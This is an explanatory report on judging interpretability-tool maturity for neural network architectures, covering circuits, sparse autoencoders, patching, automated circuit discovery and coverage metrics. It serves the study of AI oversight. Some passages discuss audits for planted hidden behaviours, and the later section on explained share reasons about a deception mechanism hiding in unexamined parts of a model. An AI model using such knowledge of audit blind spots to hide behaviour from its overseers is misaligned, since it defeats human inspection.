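# How to tell when the interpretability tools for a neural network architecture are mature

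## What interpretability tools do and why the architecture matters to them

Interpretability research tries to find out what a neural network computes between its input and its output. Engineers design the procedure that trains a network, but they do not choose the millions or billions of numbers it produces, which the network uses to turn inputs into outputs. A developer can therefore have a system that writes good code without knowing how it does so. Interpretability tools are the methods and software for finding this out. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) sets a practical standard for this knowledge: understanding a network's mechanisms should enable someone to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal, such as controlling it more precisely.

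*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reports that researchers have developed and evaluated these tools mostly on transformer language models, the kind of network behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. It leaves open how much carries over to other kinds. The computation required by a transformer's central operation grows with the square of the length of the text, so researchers have been looking for designs that need less. AI systems now search for new designs too. One such system, described in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), found 105 state-of-the-art designs in a single family. Each new design raises the question of tool maturity, meaning how far the available tools can give correct, tested and useful accounts of models built on it.

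### Architecture, weights and activations

A network's architecture is the fixed plan of which parts it has and how they connect. The weights are the numbers that training sets, and after training they normally stay the same for every input. Activations are the numbers that the parts produce while processing a particular input, so they change with the input.

A small task shows the difference between what an architecture specifies and what a model learns. Give a language model the sequence A B C A B, where each letter stands for a token (a word or a piece of one), and ask it for the next token. A model that can use patterns in its context should answer C, because C followed B the last time. No part of the transformer architecture specifies this behavior. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that ordinary components learn it during standard training.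 The architecture still limits what they can learn. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports that the mechanism occurs in simplified transformers with two layers but not in those with one.

### How a transformer completes the sequence

A transformer turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and carries one vector per position through a stack of layers. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. The parts of each layer read from it and add their results to it, so it works as a shared channel. There are two kinds of part. Attention moves information between positions. A multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately. Leaving out a rescaling step, layer $\ell$ computes

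$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

Because the parts in each layer add their outputs to the vector, the final vector equals the starting one plus the sum of those outputs. This lets a researcher ask how much each part contributed to an answer.

An attention layer contains several heads that run in parallel. For every position, a head computes a "query" and compares it with a "key" from each position it can attend to. The better the match, the more content the head copies from the key's position to the query's position.

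Two heads in different layers are enough to complete A B C A B with C. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head copies into each position some information about the token just before it, so the third position, which holds C, also carries information about B. The induction head is in the later layer. At the final position, which holds B, its query matches positions that carry information about B, so it attends to the third position, copies C from there and raises the model's score for C. This cannot happen with only one layer, because the information about B is not yet in the third position when the head makes its comparison. The rule works whatever the tokens are. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the example of "Michael Jordan", where the mechanism retrieves whatever followed "Michael" earlier in the text and stores no association between the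 two names.

### Breaking a network into readable pieces

Sharkey and colleagues describe reverse engineering as three steps: breaking the network into parts, describing what each part does, and testing the descriptions. The first step is harder than it sounds because many neurons, the obvious parts to pick, have no single meaning. This is called polysemanticity. A neuron is a single unit whose activation is one number. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

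Researchers have turned from studying individual neurons to studying features. A feature is a pattern of activation that stands for something a person can name, such as "the token before this one was B", and it may be spread over many neurons. The superposition hypothesis holds that networks represent more features than they have neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. This can work because only a few features are active at a time, which limits interference between features that share neurons.

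Superposition would explain polysemantic neurons, but it is probably not the only cause. Bricken and colleagues consider one neuron that is either on or off, and four equally likely situations, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires in only one situation, the model predicts that token perfectly and guesses among three in the remaining cases, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.8$. If it fires in two, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.7$. Training favours the lower loss, so the neuron ends up with two meanings even though nothing forced features to overlap. The team also trained models in which only one neuron could be active at once, and these still had polysemantic neurons. Changing the architecture to remove superposition therefore does not guarantee a readable network.

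The usual remedy works on a network after training. A sparse autoencoder is a small added network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. For an activation vector $x$ it finds

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i,$$

where $b$ is a constant, $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $f_i(x)$ is how strongly that feature is active. Its training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the total of the $f_i$, which drives most of them to zero. Bricken and colleagues applied this to a layer of 512 neurons, using 8 billion samples of its activations. They trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features and studied one of 4,096 in detail. The size of the dictionary is the researcher's choice, which becomes awkward when someone wants to compare two networks.

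### Testing a story about the inside

A circuit is a set of connected parts claimed to produce a particular behaviour. The idea comes from work on image models, where *Zoom In* (Olah et al., 2020) proposed that networks contain meaningful features, that interpretable circuits connect them, and that similar features and circuits appear in different models. The previous-token head and the induction head form a circuit in this sense. An explanation of a circuit should be judged by its faithfulness, which is how well it matches what the network computes. The account of the two heads above is plausible, but that is only weak evidence that it is faithful.

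Ablation is the simplest test. The researcher replaces a part's activations with a neutral value, such as zero or their average, and checks what the model gets worse at. If the proposed circuit is right, ablating either head should lower the score for C. Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads across 34 transformers. They measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, and in small models much of that improvement disappeared when they removed the induction heads. For large models, their evidence was mainly correlational.

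Activation patching is more precise. It copies activations from one input's run into another's and measures the change in some score $M$, for instance the model's preference for C over D:

$$\text{effect} = M(\text{normal run}) - M(\text{run with the part's activations replaced}).$$

Suppose the normal run is on A B C A B and the replacement activations come from A B D A B. Patching the induction head should move the answer from C towards D. Patching the previous-token head should do almost nothing, because it wrote a trace of B into the third position in both runs. The previous-token head still matters, but to see its role, the researcher has to take the replacement from a sequence such as A X C A B, where the trace is of X and the match fails. The result of a patching experiment depends on the comparison input as well as the network, so the researcher has to choose that input with the mechanism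 in mind.

### What changes in other architectures

A convolutional network, the classic design for images, slides small filters over a picture, and each filter responds to one local patch at a time. Circuit research began on networks like this, but they have no attention heads, so circuit descriptions written in terms of heads do not transfer directly to them.

A state space model, such as Mamba, reads a sequence in order and carries a fixed-size memory forward instead of looking back over all earlier tokens. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) notes that each new token therefore takes the same amount of computation, however long the text has become. In the repeated sequence, the model cannot go back to the third position when the second B arrives, so it must have already stored the fact that C followed B, before there was any sign that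 this would matter. Researchers have no attention pattern to inspect, so they must trace how the memory changes from step to step.

A mixture of experts usually keeps the rest of the transformer but replaces its MLP layers with many smaller sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The models Barez and colleagues mention have from 8 to 256 or more experts. Routing complicates patching because a copied activation may change which experts the later layers select, which mixes the effect of the patch with the effect of the new route.

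Diffusion language models produce text by refining many positions together over several rounds. They may well contain a transformer, but many experiments measure behaviour by the score of the single next token, which has no direct equivalent in a model that fills in a token along with its neighbours.

### Tools, architectures and models

Discussions of maturity often conflate three things that can vary separately: how good the tools are, how easy an architecture is to interpret, and how well anyone understands a particular trained model.

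Olsson and colleagues studied only transformers. Earlier work had explained very small, attention-only transformers almost completely, but for large ones Olsson and colleagues could offer only indirect evidence. A good result on one model is therefore a poor guide to the next, even within one broad family. Networks can also become easier to read without any improvement in the tools. Barez and colleagues describe transformers that Gao and colleagues trained with more than 99% of the weights at zero. These networks have much smaller circuits, which Gao and colleagues confirmed with ablation, a method that long predates the design. The improvement came from the architecture, but training such networks takes substantially more computing power, and keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains difficult.

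In this report, maturity describes the tools available for an architecture. A high rating would mean that a competent team could probably use those tools to get a trustworthy account of a model with that architecture, whether or not any team has done so for a given model.

### What could count as maturity

Several achievements could serve as milestones:

- First feature pictures, like the images of edges and more complex patterns that Zeiler and Fergus drew from a convolutional network in 2014, would show that the architecture holds something a person can recognise.
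- A validated circuit would show that researchers can trace one behaviour through connected parts and confirm the result by intervening on them.
- Automated circuit discovery, in which a program tests connections and discards those the behaviour does not need, would show that the search no longer depends on a specialist's patience.
- An audit that catches a planted behaviour, which is a hidden habit or goal trained into a model on purpose so that auditors can be scored on finding it, would show that the tools help people who do not know the answer beforehand.
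- High coverage, meaning that an explanation accounts for a large share of a network's parts, activations or behaviour, would show that little remains unexamined.

An audit result means little without a comparison. The usual comparison is the black-box baseline, which is what an auditor achieves using only the model's inputs and outputs. If the auditor does as well this way, the interpretability tools have added nothing to that audit.

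Which of these deserves the most weight depends on what maturity means. One view is that it is a sequence of technical firsts, so an architecture's tools advance as researchers achieve on it what they have already achieved on others. Another is that it depends on the share of the network explained, on the grounds that a few well-understood circuits reveal little about the rest. People who must decide whether a system is safe to use tend to care about success in audits and practical tasks. The most demanding view is that tools are mature when researchers can use them to predict and prove what a model will do, including on inputs nobody has tried.

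The four views disagree on three points, and a recent comparison of Mamba, a state space model, with the transformer Pythia bears on two of them. The first is whether borrowed tools give correct results on a new architecture. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) finds nearly complete agreement between the two models' features and infers that transformer methods probably carry over to state space models. However, matching features are at best indirect evidence that a method for tracing circuits will work. The second is whether scores can be compared across architectures. The comparison used a dictionary of 12,288 features for Mamba and one of 32,768 for Pythia, and the paper notes that the larger dictionary offers more chances of a match and may inflate the agreement. Ranking architectures by score has no clear meaning without measurement invariance,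 the property that a given score means the same thing in each group being compared. The third is what a maturity rating entitles anyone to rely on, since a developer or regulator will usually want to draw a conclusion about one particular model from a rating that describes the tools.

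## The view that maturity is a sequence of technical firsts

On this view, the tools for an architecture mature by reaching a series of milestones, mainly the first feature pictures, the first validated circuit and the first automated circuit discovery. The case for measuring maturity this way is mostly practical. Researchers publish their firsts, so anyone can check the dates and the evidence without having to settle what understanding is or get access to a company's private models. Because each milestone is a task, one can at least try to define it for Mamba or a diffusion model as well as for a transformer. There is also some reason to expect the milestones to build on each other, since it is hard to write a program that searches for circuits before anyone has found a few by hand to check it against.

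### A scale borrowed from engineering

The obvious model for such a ladder is NASA's scale of technology readiness levels. Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez (2026), in *RAIL*, describe its nine levels, which run from the observation of basic principles (level 1) to a system proven in operation (level 9). The European Commission and defence agencies adopted the scale for funding and purchasing decisions because it is simple and not tied to one kind of technology. Interpretability researchers have also proposed ladders, such as Evan Hubinger's levels of transparency, but NASA's has been used for decades.

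When Lavin and colleagues adapted the scale to machine learning, they required a project to pass a review by people from several disciplines before moving up. They also allowed it to move back down, which they call a switchback. The European Commission's AI Watch kept the nine levels but found that a level means little until someone states how wide a range of tasks the technology has to cover. A system can reach the top of the scale for one narrow task while a general version is still basic research. A method for finding circuits could easily be in the same position, ready for one kind of sentence but far from ready for ordinary text.

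Ordinal scales have well-known weaknesses. Their levels have an order but no fixed spacing. Moving from level 3 to 4 might take a month and from 4 to 5 a decade, so neither the difference between two architectures' levels nor an average of levels has a clear meaning. A single level also hides differences between the parts it summarizes. Vasquez and colleagues cite case studies by Browne and colleagues in which commercially mature systems, at level 9 on NASA's scale, scored as low as 1 on a scale that accounted for AI-specific risks. One remedy is to set the overall level to the lowest of its parts. This prevents a strong result from offsetting a weak one, but it discards information about the other parts. The expert panels that usually assign levels also sometimes disagree.

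### When each first arrived

Convolutional networks could plausibly be dated from 1989, when Yann LeCun and colleagues trained one to read handwritten digits, or from 2012, when AlexNet made the design famous. Zeiler and Fergus visualized AlexNet's filters in 2014. *Zoom In* proposed circuits in image models in 2020, but 2021 is the better date for a validated circuit, because Cammarata and colleagues published a study that year that used ablation to test a curve-detecting circuit.

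The transformer dates from 2017. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced and tested a circuit for a natural-language task in GPT-2 small, an early language model. If toy models count, the first circuit dates from 2021, when Elhage and colleagues found the induction circuit in a two-layer transformer without MLPs. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC, a program that searches for circuits.

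The feature stage is harder to date for models that read text because they have no obvious counterpart to a feature picture. Researchers were mapping attention by 2019, but these maps show which positions a head attends to, not what it represents. The dictionary features that Bricken and colleagues extracted in 2023 are more like feature pictures.

| Milestone | Convolutional networks | Lag from 1989 (from 2012) | Transformers | Lag from 2017 |
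|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture introduced | 1989 (AlexNet 2012) | – | 2017 | – |
| First feature pictures | 2014 | 25 years (2) | 2019 for attention maps, 2023 for dictionary features | 2 or 6 years |
| First validated circuit | 2021 | 32 years (9) | 2022 | 5 years |
| First automated circuit discovery | no clear first | – | 2023 | 6 years |

The lag to a validated circuit fell from 32 years for image models to five for transformers, or from nine to five if image models are dated from AlexNet. The choice of starting date affects the lag more than the choice of architecture does. Some of the drop also occurred because people studying transformers took the idea of a circuit from work on image models. A new architecture could now reach the same firsts quickly without any improvement in the tools. Researchers have already reported circuits in Mamba, for example.

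The technical firsts also do not come in a fixed order. Transformers followed the same order as convolutional networks only if attention maps count as pictures of features; otherwise, the validated circuit came before the features. Recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one step at a time, fit the order even less well. According to Barez and colleagues, Giles and colleagues were already modelling such a network's decisions in 1992 as a finite-state automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed set of states as it reads. This model is an account of the network's mechanism, yet researchers did not begin cataloguing what individual neurons in these networks track, such as quotation marks and brackets, until 2015. Counting Elman's 1991 plots of hidden states as pictures of features would restore the order, but by that standard almost any picture would count.

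Technical firsts can also be hard to date. The blank cell is for the first automated discovery of a circuit in a convolutional network, which the short history of the field by Barez and colleagues does not date. The date for transformers is debatable too. Conmy and colleagues compared ACDC with two older pruning methods, from 2019 and 2021, which they had adapted to the same task. Whether ACDC was first depends on when pruning a network counts as discovering a circuit.

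### Drawing what a unit responds to

The best-known way to draw a feature is to optimise an input. The researcher picks a unit, such as one filter in a convolutional network, and starts with an image of random noise. A gradient calculation then shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the unit's activation. The program nudges every pixel in the direction that raises it and repeats this many times:

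$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta\,\nabla_x\big[a(x_t) - \lambda R(x_t)\big].$$

Here $x_t$ is the image after $t$ steps, $a$ is the unit's activation, $\eta$ is the step size, and $R$ is a penalty on noisy images with weight $\lambda$. Without such a penalty, the process tends to produce speckled patterns that excite the unit but nobody can recognise. Zeiler and Fergus instead traced activations back to the pixels that caused them.

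An optimised picture shows what would excite the unit most, which may not resemble anything the network normally receives. If the unit is polysemantic, the picture may show only one of its meanings. The method also requires changing the input gradually, which is possible with pixels but not with words, since there is no small step from "Mary" towards "John". Researchers studying language models usually read the texts on which a feature is most active instead. This milestone therefore has to be redefined for the most widely used architecture, although it sounds as if it applies to any.

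### A circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues studied sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", for example, the next word should be "Mary". They call the task indirect object identification, because Mary is the indirect object of the second clause. They chose it partly because a simple procedure solves it: list the names, drop any that occurs twice, and output the one left. GPT-2 small scores the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. They measured the margin with the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for the right name minus its raw score for the wrong one. It averaged 3.56, equivalent to odds of about 35 to 1 in favor of the right name.

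The team worked backwards from the output with path patching. This version of activation patching changes what one head sends to chosen later parts and leaves its other connections alone. The replacement activations came from sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, so no name was repeated and the model had nothing to work out. The search led to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, in seven groups. Five of the groups carry out the procedure:

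1. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and record where it was. Induction heads, with help from previous token heads, do the same job by another route.
2. At the end of the sentence, S-inhibition heads pick up this record and steer later heads away from "John" (S stands for subject).
3. Name mover heads attend to the name that remains and copy it to the output.

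The other two groups were a surprise. Negative name mover heads lower the score of the right answer, perhaps because this limits the loss when the model is wrong. Backup name mover heads normally contribute little, but they take over the copying when the researchers remove the regular name movers.

The evidence for these roles is fairly detailed. The name movers gave the right name an average attention of 0.59. In a separate test of copying, they placed the name they received among the top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The account also led to a successful prediction. If the model works by detecting repeated names, a second mention of Mary should make it more likely to choose the wrong name. When the researchers added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model rated the wrong name as more likely 23% of the time, compared with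 0.4% when the added sentence repeated John instead. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit.

### Necessity and sufficiency

A circuit is validated, in the usual sense, when interventions show that the behaviour depends on it and that it can produce the behaviour without the rest of the network. Barez and colleagues turn these two conditions into scores. For a set of parts $S$ and a measure of performance $M$, averaged over inputs,

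$$\text{necessity}(S) = 1 - \frac{M(\text{run with } S \text{ replaced})}{M(\text{normal run})},$$

$$\text{sufficiency}(S) = \frac{M(\text{run with everything outside } S \text{ replaced})}{M(\text{normal run})}.$$

Wang and colleagues replaced the activations of every attention head outside the circuit in GPT-2 small. The logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit's sufficiency is 3.10/3.56, or about 0.87. This figure is slightly too high, because the team left the MLPs running, and the model cannot do the task with all the MLPs after the first layer removed.

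The heads that write the answer score very differently on necessity. Removing all the name movers at once lowered the logit difference by only 5%, a necessity of 0.05, because the backups compensated. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, show that this compensation can reverse a ranking of heads by importance. When they patched one group of heads and let the rest of the model react, the backups had a larger effect than the name movers, 0.74 against 0.14. When they also held later parts of the network at their normal values to prevent compensation, the name movers had the larger effect, 1.16 against 0.60.

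To address this problem, Wang and colleagues added a test of completeness. In their example, a model has two identical circuits, either of which can produce the answer, so a researcher who finds only one gets a perfect sufficiency score but misses half the mechanism. They removed the same heads from the circuit and the full model and checked whether the two still behaved alike. The two did when the heads were chosen at random. But when a program searched for the heads whose removal made them differ most, the gap in logit difference reached 3.09, nearly as large as the full model's logit difference with no heads removed.

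The same paper shows that more than one circuit can fit a behaviour. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, while the larger circuit the team chose missed by 0.46. The simpler circuit is at least as good on sufficiency alone. The reasons to prefer the larger one come from the completeness tests, but both did about equally badly in the worst-case search. According to Barez and colleagues, circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and they typically explain 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour.

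### Causal scrubbing and the choice of ablation

Both scores test which parts matter, but a circuit also includes a hypothesis about what each part does. Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, tests that hypothesis directly. If the hypothesis correctly describes the information a part carries, that part's activations should be interchangeable between any two inputs that agree on that information. The researcher swaps them and checks whether the behaviour persists.

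Wang and colleagues ran a check with the same logic. They believed that the early heads mainly pass on the position of the first "John", not the name itself, so they replaced these heads' outputs with those from sentences that had a different repeated name in the same places. This did less than 8% of the damage that patching the S-inhibition heads does, while replacements that carried the wrong position did at least 88%. Full causal scrubbing is far more demanding, because it makes such swaps separately along every path from input to output. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so the test is often impossible to run in practice.

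Their main finding concerns the cheaper tests. Anyone who ablates part of a transformer has to make six choices:

- how finely to divide the model;
- whether to replace a part's whole output, a single connection or a complete path;
- what value to put in its place;
- which token positions to change;
- whether to damage a normal run or repair a corrupted one;
- whether to act on the circuit or on everything else.

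The options Miller and colleagues list give 384 combinations, although not all of them make sense. Seven earlier papers had each used a different one. Miller and colleagues found that seemingly minor changes often shift a circuit's faithfulness score significantly, in the GPT-2 circuit and in others. For example, Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections but tested it by replacing the outputs of whole heads. The replacement value also matters because it determines what the circuit has to do. Using an average over similar sentences keeps the shared grammar, so the circuit only has to supply the names, while using zeros removes the grammar as well.

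A circuit can pass under one reasonable validation method and do much worse under another, so the date in the table for "first validated circuit" depends on which method the judges accept.

### Automating the search

Conmy and colleagues describe circuit research as three steps. First, the researcher chooses a behaviour, example inputs and a score. Second, the researcher chooses a level of detail, such as heads and MLPs or single neurons, and represents the model as a graph of parts and connections. Third, the researcher runs a long series of patching experiments to remove whatever isn't needed for the behaviour. ACDC automates only the third step.

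It starts from the output and works back towards the input. At each part, it takes the incoming connections one at a time and replaces what passes along the connection with the value from a corrupted input, in which the behaviour is absent. It then measures how far the model's predictions have moved from the original ones. If $G$ is the full model, $H$ the graph so far and $H'$ the graph without the connection, ACDC deletes the connection for good when

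$$D(G, H') - D(G, H) < \tau,$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of predicted probabilities differ, and $\tau$ is a threshold that the researcher sets. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit.

One test used prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. It was less reliable in other settings. It tended to miss heads that make the right answer less likely, such as the negative name movers. On two tiny transformers that engineers had built to run a known algorithm, it did poorly when it replaced activations with corrupted ones but recovered the circuit perfectly when it replaced them with zeros.

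ACDC is also slow, since it has to run the model again for every connection. Attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate. If $h$ is the activation that passes along a connection, then

$$\text{effect} \approx \frac{\partial M}{\partial h} \cdot (h_{\text{normal}} - h_{\text{corrupted}}).$$

Suppose $M$ rises by 2 for each unit of $h$, and the corrupted input would lower $h$ by 0.3. The estimated effect of the patch on $M$ is then −0.6. Two forward passes supply the activations and one backward pass supplies all the slopes, so the number of passes does not grow with the number of connections. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, report that, averaged over tasks, this method recovered known circuits better than earlier methods, including ACDC. The estimate is inaccurate when $M$'s response to $h$ is far from linear. A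 common fix, integrated gradients, averages the slope over several points between the two inputs.

These results share the weakness that people found the "known" circuits by hand, and Conmy and colleagues warn that these circuits probably include unimportant connections and omit some important ones.

### A benchmark for circuit finders

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, get around this by scoring what a circuit does, whether or not it matches an earlier one. Their Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark covers indirect objects, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours and school science questions. The models range from GPT-2 small, with 117 million parameters, to Llama 3.1, with 8 billion, and all of them are transformers. For a circuit $C$ in a network $N$, with $m$ the logit difference and $\varnothing$ the network with every part ablated, the faithfulness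 score is

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

This is a version of sufficiency, corrected for the model's score when no connections are left. The benchmark measures $f$ at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and summarizes the resulting curve with two numbers. CPR is the area under the curve, and higher is better. CMD is the area between the curve and 1, so a CMD of zero would mean that circuits of every size behave just like the full model.

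Attribution patching with integrated gradients did best overall in the first results. On indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, it had a CMD of 0.03, against 0.75 for random circuits. On a model that the team trained to contain a known circuit, the best method scored 0.81, where 1 is perfect, and random choice scored 0.44. Exact patching of one connection at a time scored only 0.28. Mueller and colleagues had to run it on fewer examples because it is slow, and they note that testing connections separately may not predict what happens when several are patched at once. A second part of the benchmark tests how well methods can locate a given concept in a model's activations. Sparse autoencoder features did no better than ordinary neurons, so this result does not support dating the transformer's feature rung to 2023.

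Scores have since improved. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a public competition in which three teams entered the circuit track. A combination of several existing methods got the highest CPR scores, and another entry got especially good CMD scores by filtering out connections whose effect switched between helpful and harmful from sample to sample. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), a modified gradient method had the best CMD on three of the five tasks for Llama 3.1. The largest jump came in September 2026, when Arora, Acharya and colleagues, in *Matryoshka attribution*, trained a ranking of a model's parts for all circuit sizes at once and reached an average CPR of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up.

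A score of 5.6 looks odd for a measure of faithfulness, since a circuit that matched the full model at every size would score 1. Scores can exceed 1 because the logit difference has no upper limit. A circuit can favour the right answer far more strongly than the model does, and CPR counts the excess as a gain. Arora and colleagues point out this flaw, and also note that the linear size scale gives most of the weight to large circuits, so even a random ordering scores about 0.25.

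Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared these circuits with the output of their own method a month later and found that most of the CPR lead came from overshooting. On 1 − CMD, where 1 is perfect, their own circuits averaged about 0.76 over twelve pairs of model and task, and those of Arora and colleagues averaged about 0.08. Vaidyanathan and colleagues have a stake in the comparison. They report that the rival circuits recover the behaviour at smaller sizes, but that their own did better on necessity. They also checked for side effects by removing each circuit and testing the model on other tasks. In one of their three models, the heads picked by an attribution method were about as necessary as any other method's on four of five tasks, but on three tasks removing them did more harm elsewhere than to the target. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for this work, reports several such measures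 separately because they need not agree. Researchers can find transformer circuits much faster than in 2022, but they have not settled on how to judge whether a circuit is good.

### What a first is evidence of

A technical first shows that something can be done in at least one case. The GPT-2 circuit explains how GPT-2 small handles one sentence pattern, generated from 15 templates. The model gets 92% of the benchmark's indirect object questions right, but at most 10% on any of the other tasks. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, Wang and colleagues found that a small set of heads again drove the output directly, but not all of them attended to the names.

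Researchers also tend to choose behaviours with a clean algorithm behind them, which is reasonable because these are easier to study. Barez and colleagues note that papers may leave out the failures. A first therefore shows what a skilled team managed on a favourable case, possibly after several attempts on less favourable ones. Maturity, as defined earlier, depends on what a competent team could probably do with a model it did not choose for convenience.

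Defenders of the sequence can answer much of this criticism by setting stricter conditions for each step. A step would count only after a separate team had repeated the result on other behaviours and models, and each entry would state its scope. Readiness levels already work like this. AI Watch insists on stating scope, and the machine-learning version includes reviews and switchbacks to earlier levels. The entry for circuits in transformers might then read: "short templated tasks, models of up to 8 billion parameters, sufficiency tested on a shared benchmark, necessity measured less often". That is more modest than "first validated circuit, 2022", and more useful to someone deciding whether to rely on the tools. A later finding could also downgrade an entry, as the work on ablation choices arguably should have done.

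Replication needs some care now that AI agents do part of the research. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), GPT-5 describes the GPT-2 circuit, including groups of heads and the numbers of particular heads, and wrongly credits the work to Anthropic. An agent that appears to rediscover this circuit may be reproducing it from its training data. A convincing replication would use a behaviour that nobody has published on.

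The reply answers the complaint about small models and hand-picked tasks well, but it gives an architecture different levels for different scopes instead of one overall level. Since the rungs also have no fixed order, the result is closer to a checklist than a ladder. The checklist is a reasonable way to record what people have done on an architecture, but it doesn't show how much remains unexplained, because even a hundred replicated circuits could cover only a small part of what a large model does.

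## The view that maturity is the share of the network explained

People who hold this view call the tools for an architecture mature only when those tools can explain a high share of a model, because otherwise a search that finds nothing is weak evidence that nothing is there. Suppose a team looks for deception in a language model, examines 30% of the model's computation and finds no sign of it. A mechanism for deceiving users could still be in the other 70%.

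A short calculation shows how much. Let $p$ be the probability, before the search, that the model contains such a mechanism, and $c$ the chance that the search would find it if it were there. After a search that finds nothing, the probability becomes

$$\frac{p(1-c)}{1-pc}.$$

If $p$ is 10% and the search would find the mechanism 30% of the time, finding nothing only lowers the probability to about 7%. If the search would find it 95% of the time, finding nothing lowers the probability to about 0.6%.

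This treats the share examined as the chance of detection, which is right if the mechanism sits in one place, is equally likely to be anywhere, and looks suspicious to anyone who sees it. If the mechanism were spread over ten places and seeing any one of them were enough to catch it, a search of 30% would miss it only about 3% of the time. But the examined part is not a random sample, because researchers explain what is easiest to explain, and nobody knows whether deception is in that part. Chris Olah, who heads interpretability research at Anthropic, has suggested that much of a neural network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter" (quoted in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*). Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial understanding among the risks of using interpretability for safety.

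### Shares of activation, performance and behaviour

The share of a network explained can mean the share of its activations, performance, behaviour or parts, and these figures can differ widely for the same model.

For activations, the usual measure is the fraction of variance unexplained. If $x$ is an activation vector, $\hat x$ is the reconstruction by a sparse autoencoder and $\bar x$ is the average activation, then

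$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\bar x\rVert^2}.$$

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for always guessing the average, so coverage is 1 − FVU. Coverage weights patterns by their variance, which may not match their importance to the model's behavior. A pattern that makes up 1% of the variance might decide whether the model refuses a request, and a dictionary that missed it entirely could still reach 99% coverage.

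Loss recovered measures performance instead. A language model's loss is low when it gives high probability to the tokens that actually come next. The researcher replaces the activations with their reconstructions, lets the model carry on from there, and compares the new loss $L_{\text{rec}}$ with the original loss $L$ and with the loss $L_0$ after ablating the activations altogether:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_0 - L_{\text{rec}}}{L_0 - L}.$$

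Take a model with a loss of 2.0 that rises to 2.2 with the reconstruction and to 10 when the researcher sets the activations to zero. The score is 7.8/8.0, or 97.5%. If the researcher had used average activations as the baseline, and the loss had risen only to 6, the same dictionary would have scored 95%. (Baselines cause more trouble when the two scores come from different architectures.)

The interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq, in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, objects that this measure makes dictionaries look better than they are. Nobody can tell from the percentage how good a reconstruction is unless they also know the original loss and the baseline. Bushnaq adds that a dictionary could capture only half of a model's features, or even a tenth, and still raise the loss by only a small fraction of a unit. A rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is also much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0,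 though both are increases of 0.5.

Converting the lost performance into training compute gives a better sense of scale. Loss falls predictably as developers spend more computing power on training, roughly as $L = aC^{-\alpha}$, where $C$ is the compute and $a$ and $\alpha$ are constants fitted to a family of models. One can then ask how much compute would have produced a model as bad as the one with the reconstruction in it:

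$$\frac{C_{\text{rec}}}{C} = \left(\frac{L}{L_{\text{rec}}}\right)^{1/\alpha}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$, about the value that Kaplan and colleagues estimated for language models in 2020, the dictionary in the example recovers 97.5% of the loss but leaves performance equivalent to training with only $(2.0/2.2)^{20}$, or about 15%, of the compute. The conversion also distinguishes Bushnaq's two cases, since the rise in loss from 4.5 to 5.0 leaves 12% of the compute and the rise from 1.5 to 2.0 leaves 0.3%. When Gao and colleagues at OpenAI applied this conversion to GPT-4 in 2024, a dictionary of 16 million features left it predicting text about as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute. The result depends on the fitted curve, and someone has to fit a new one for each new architecture.

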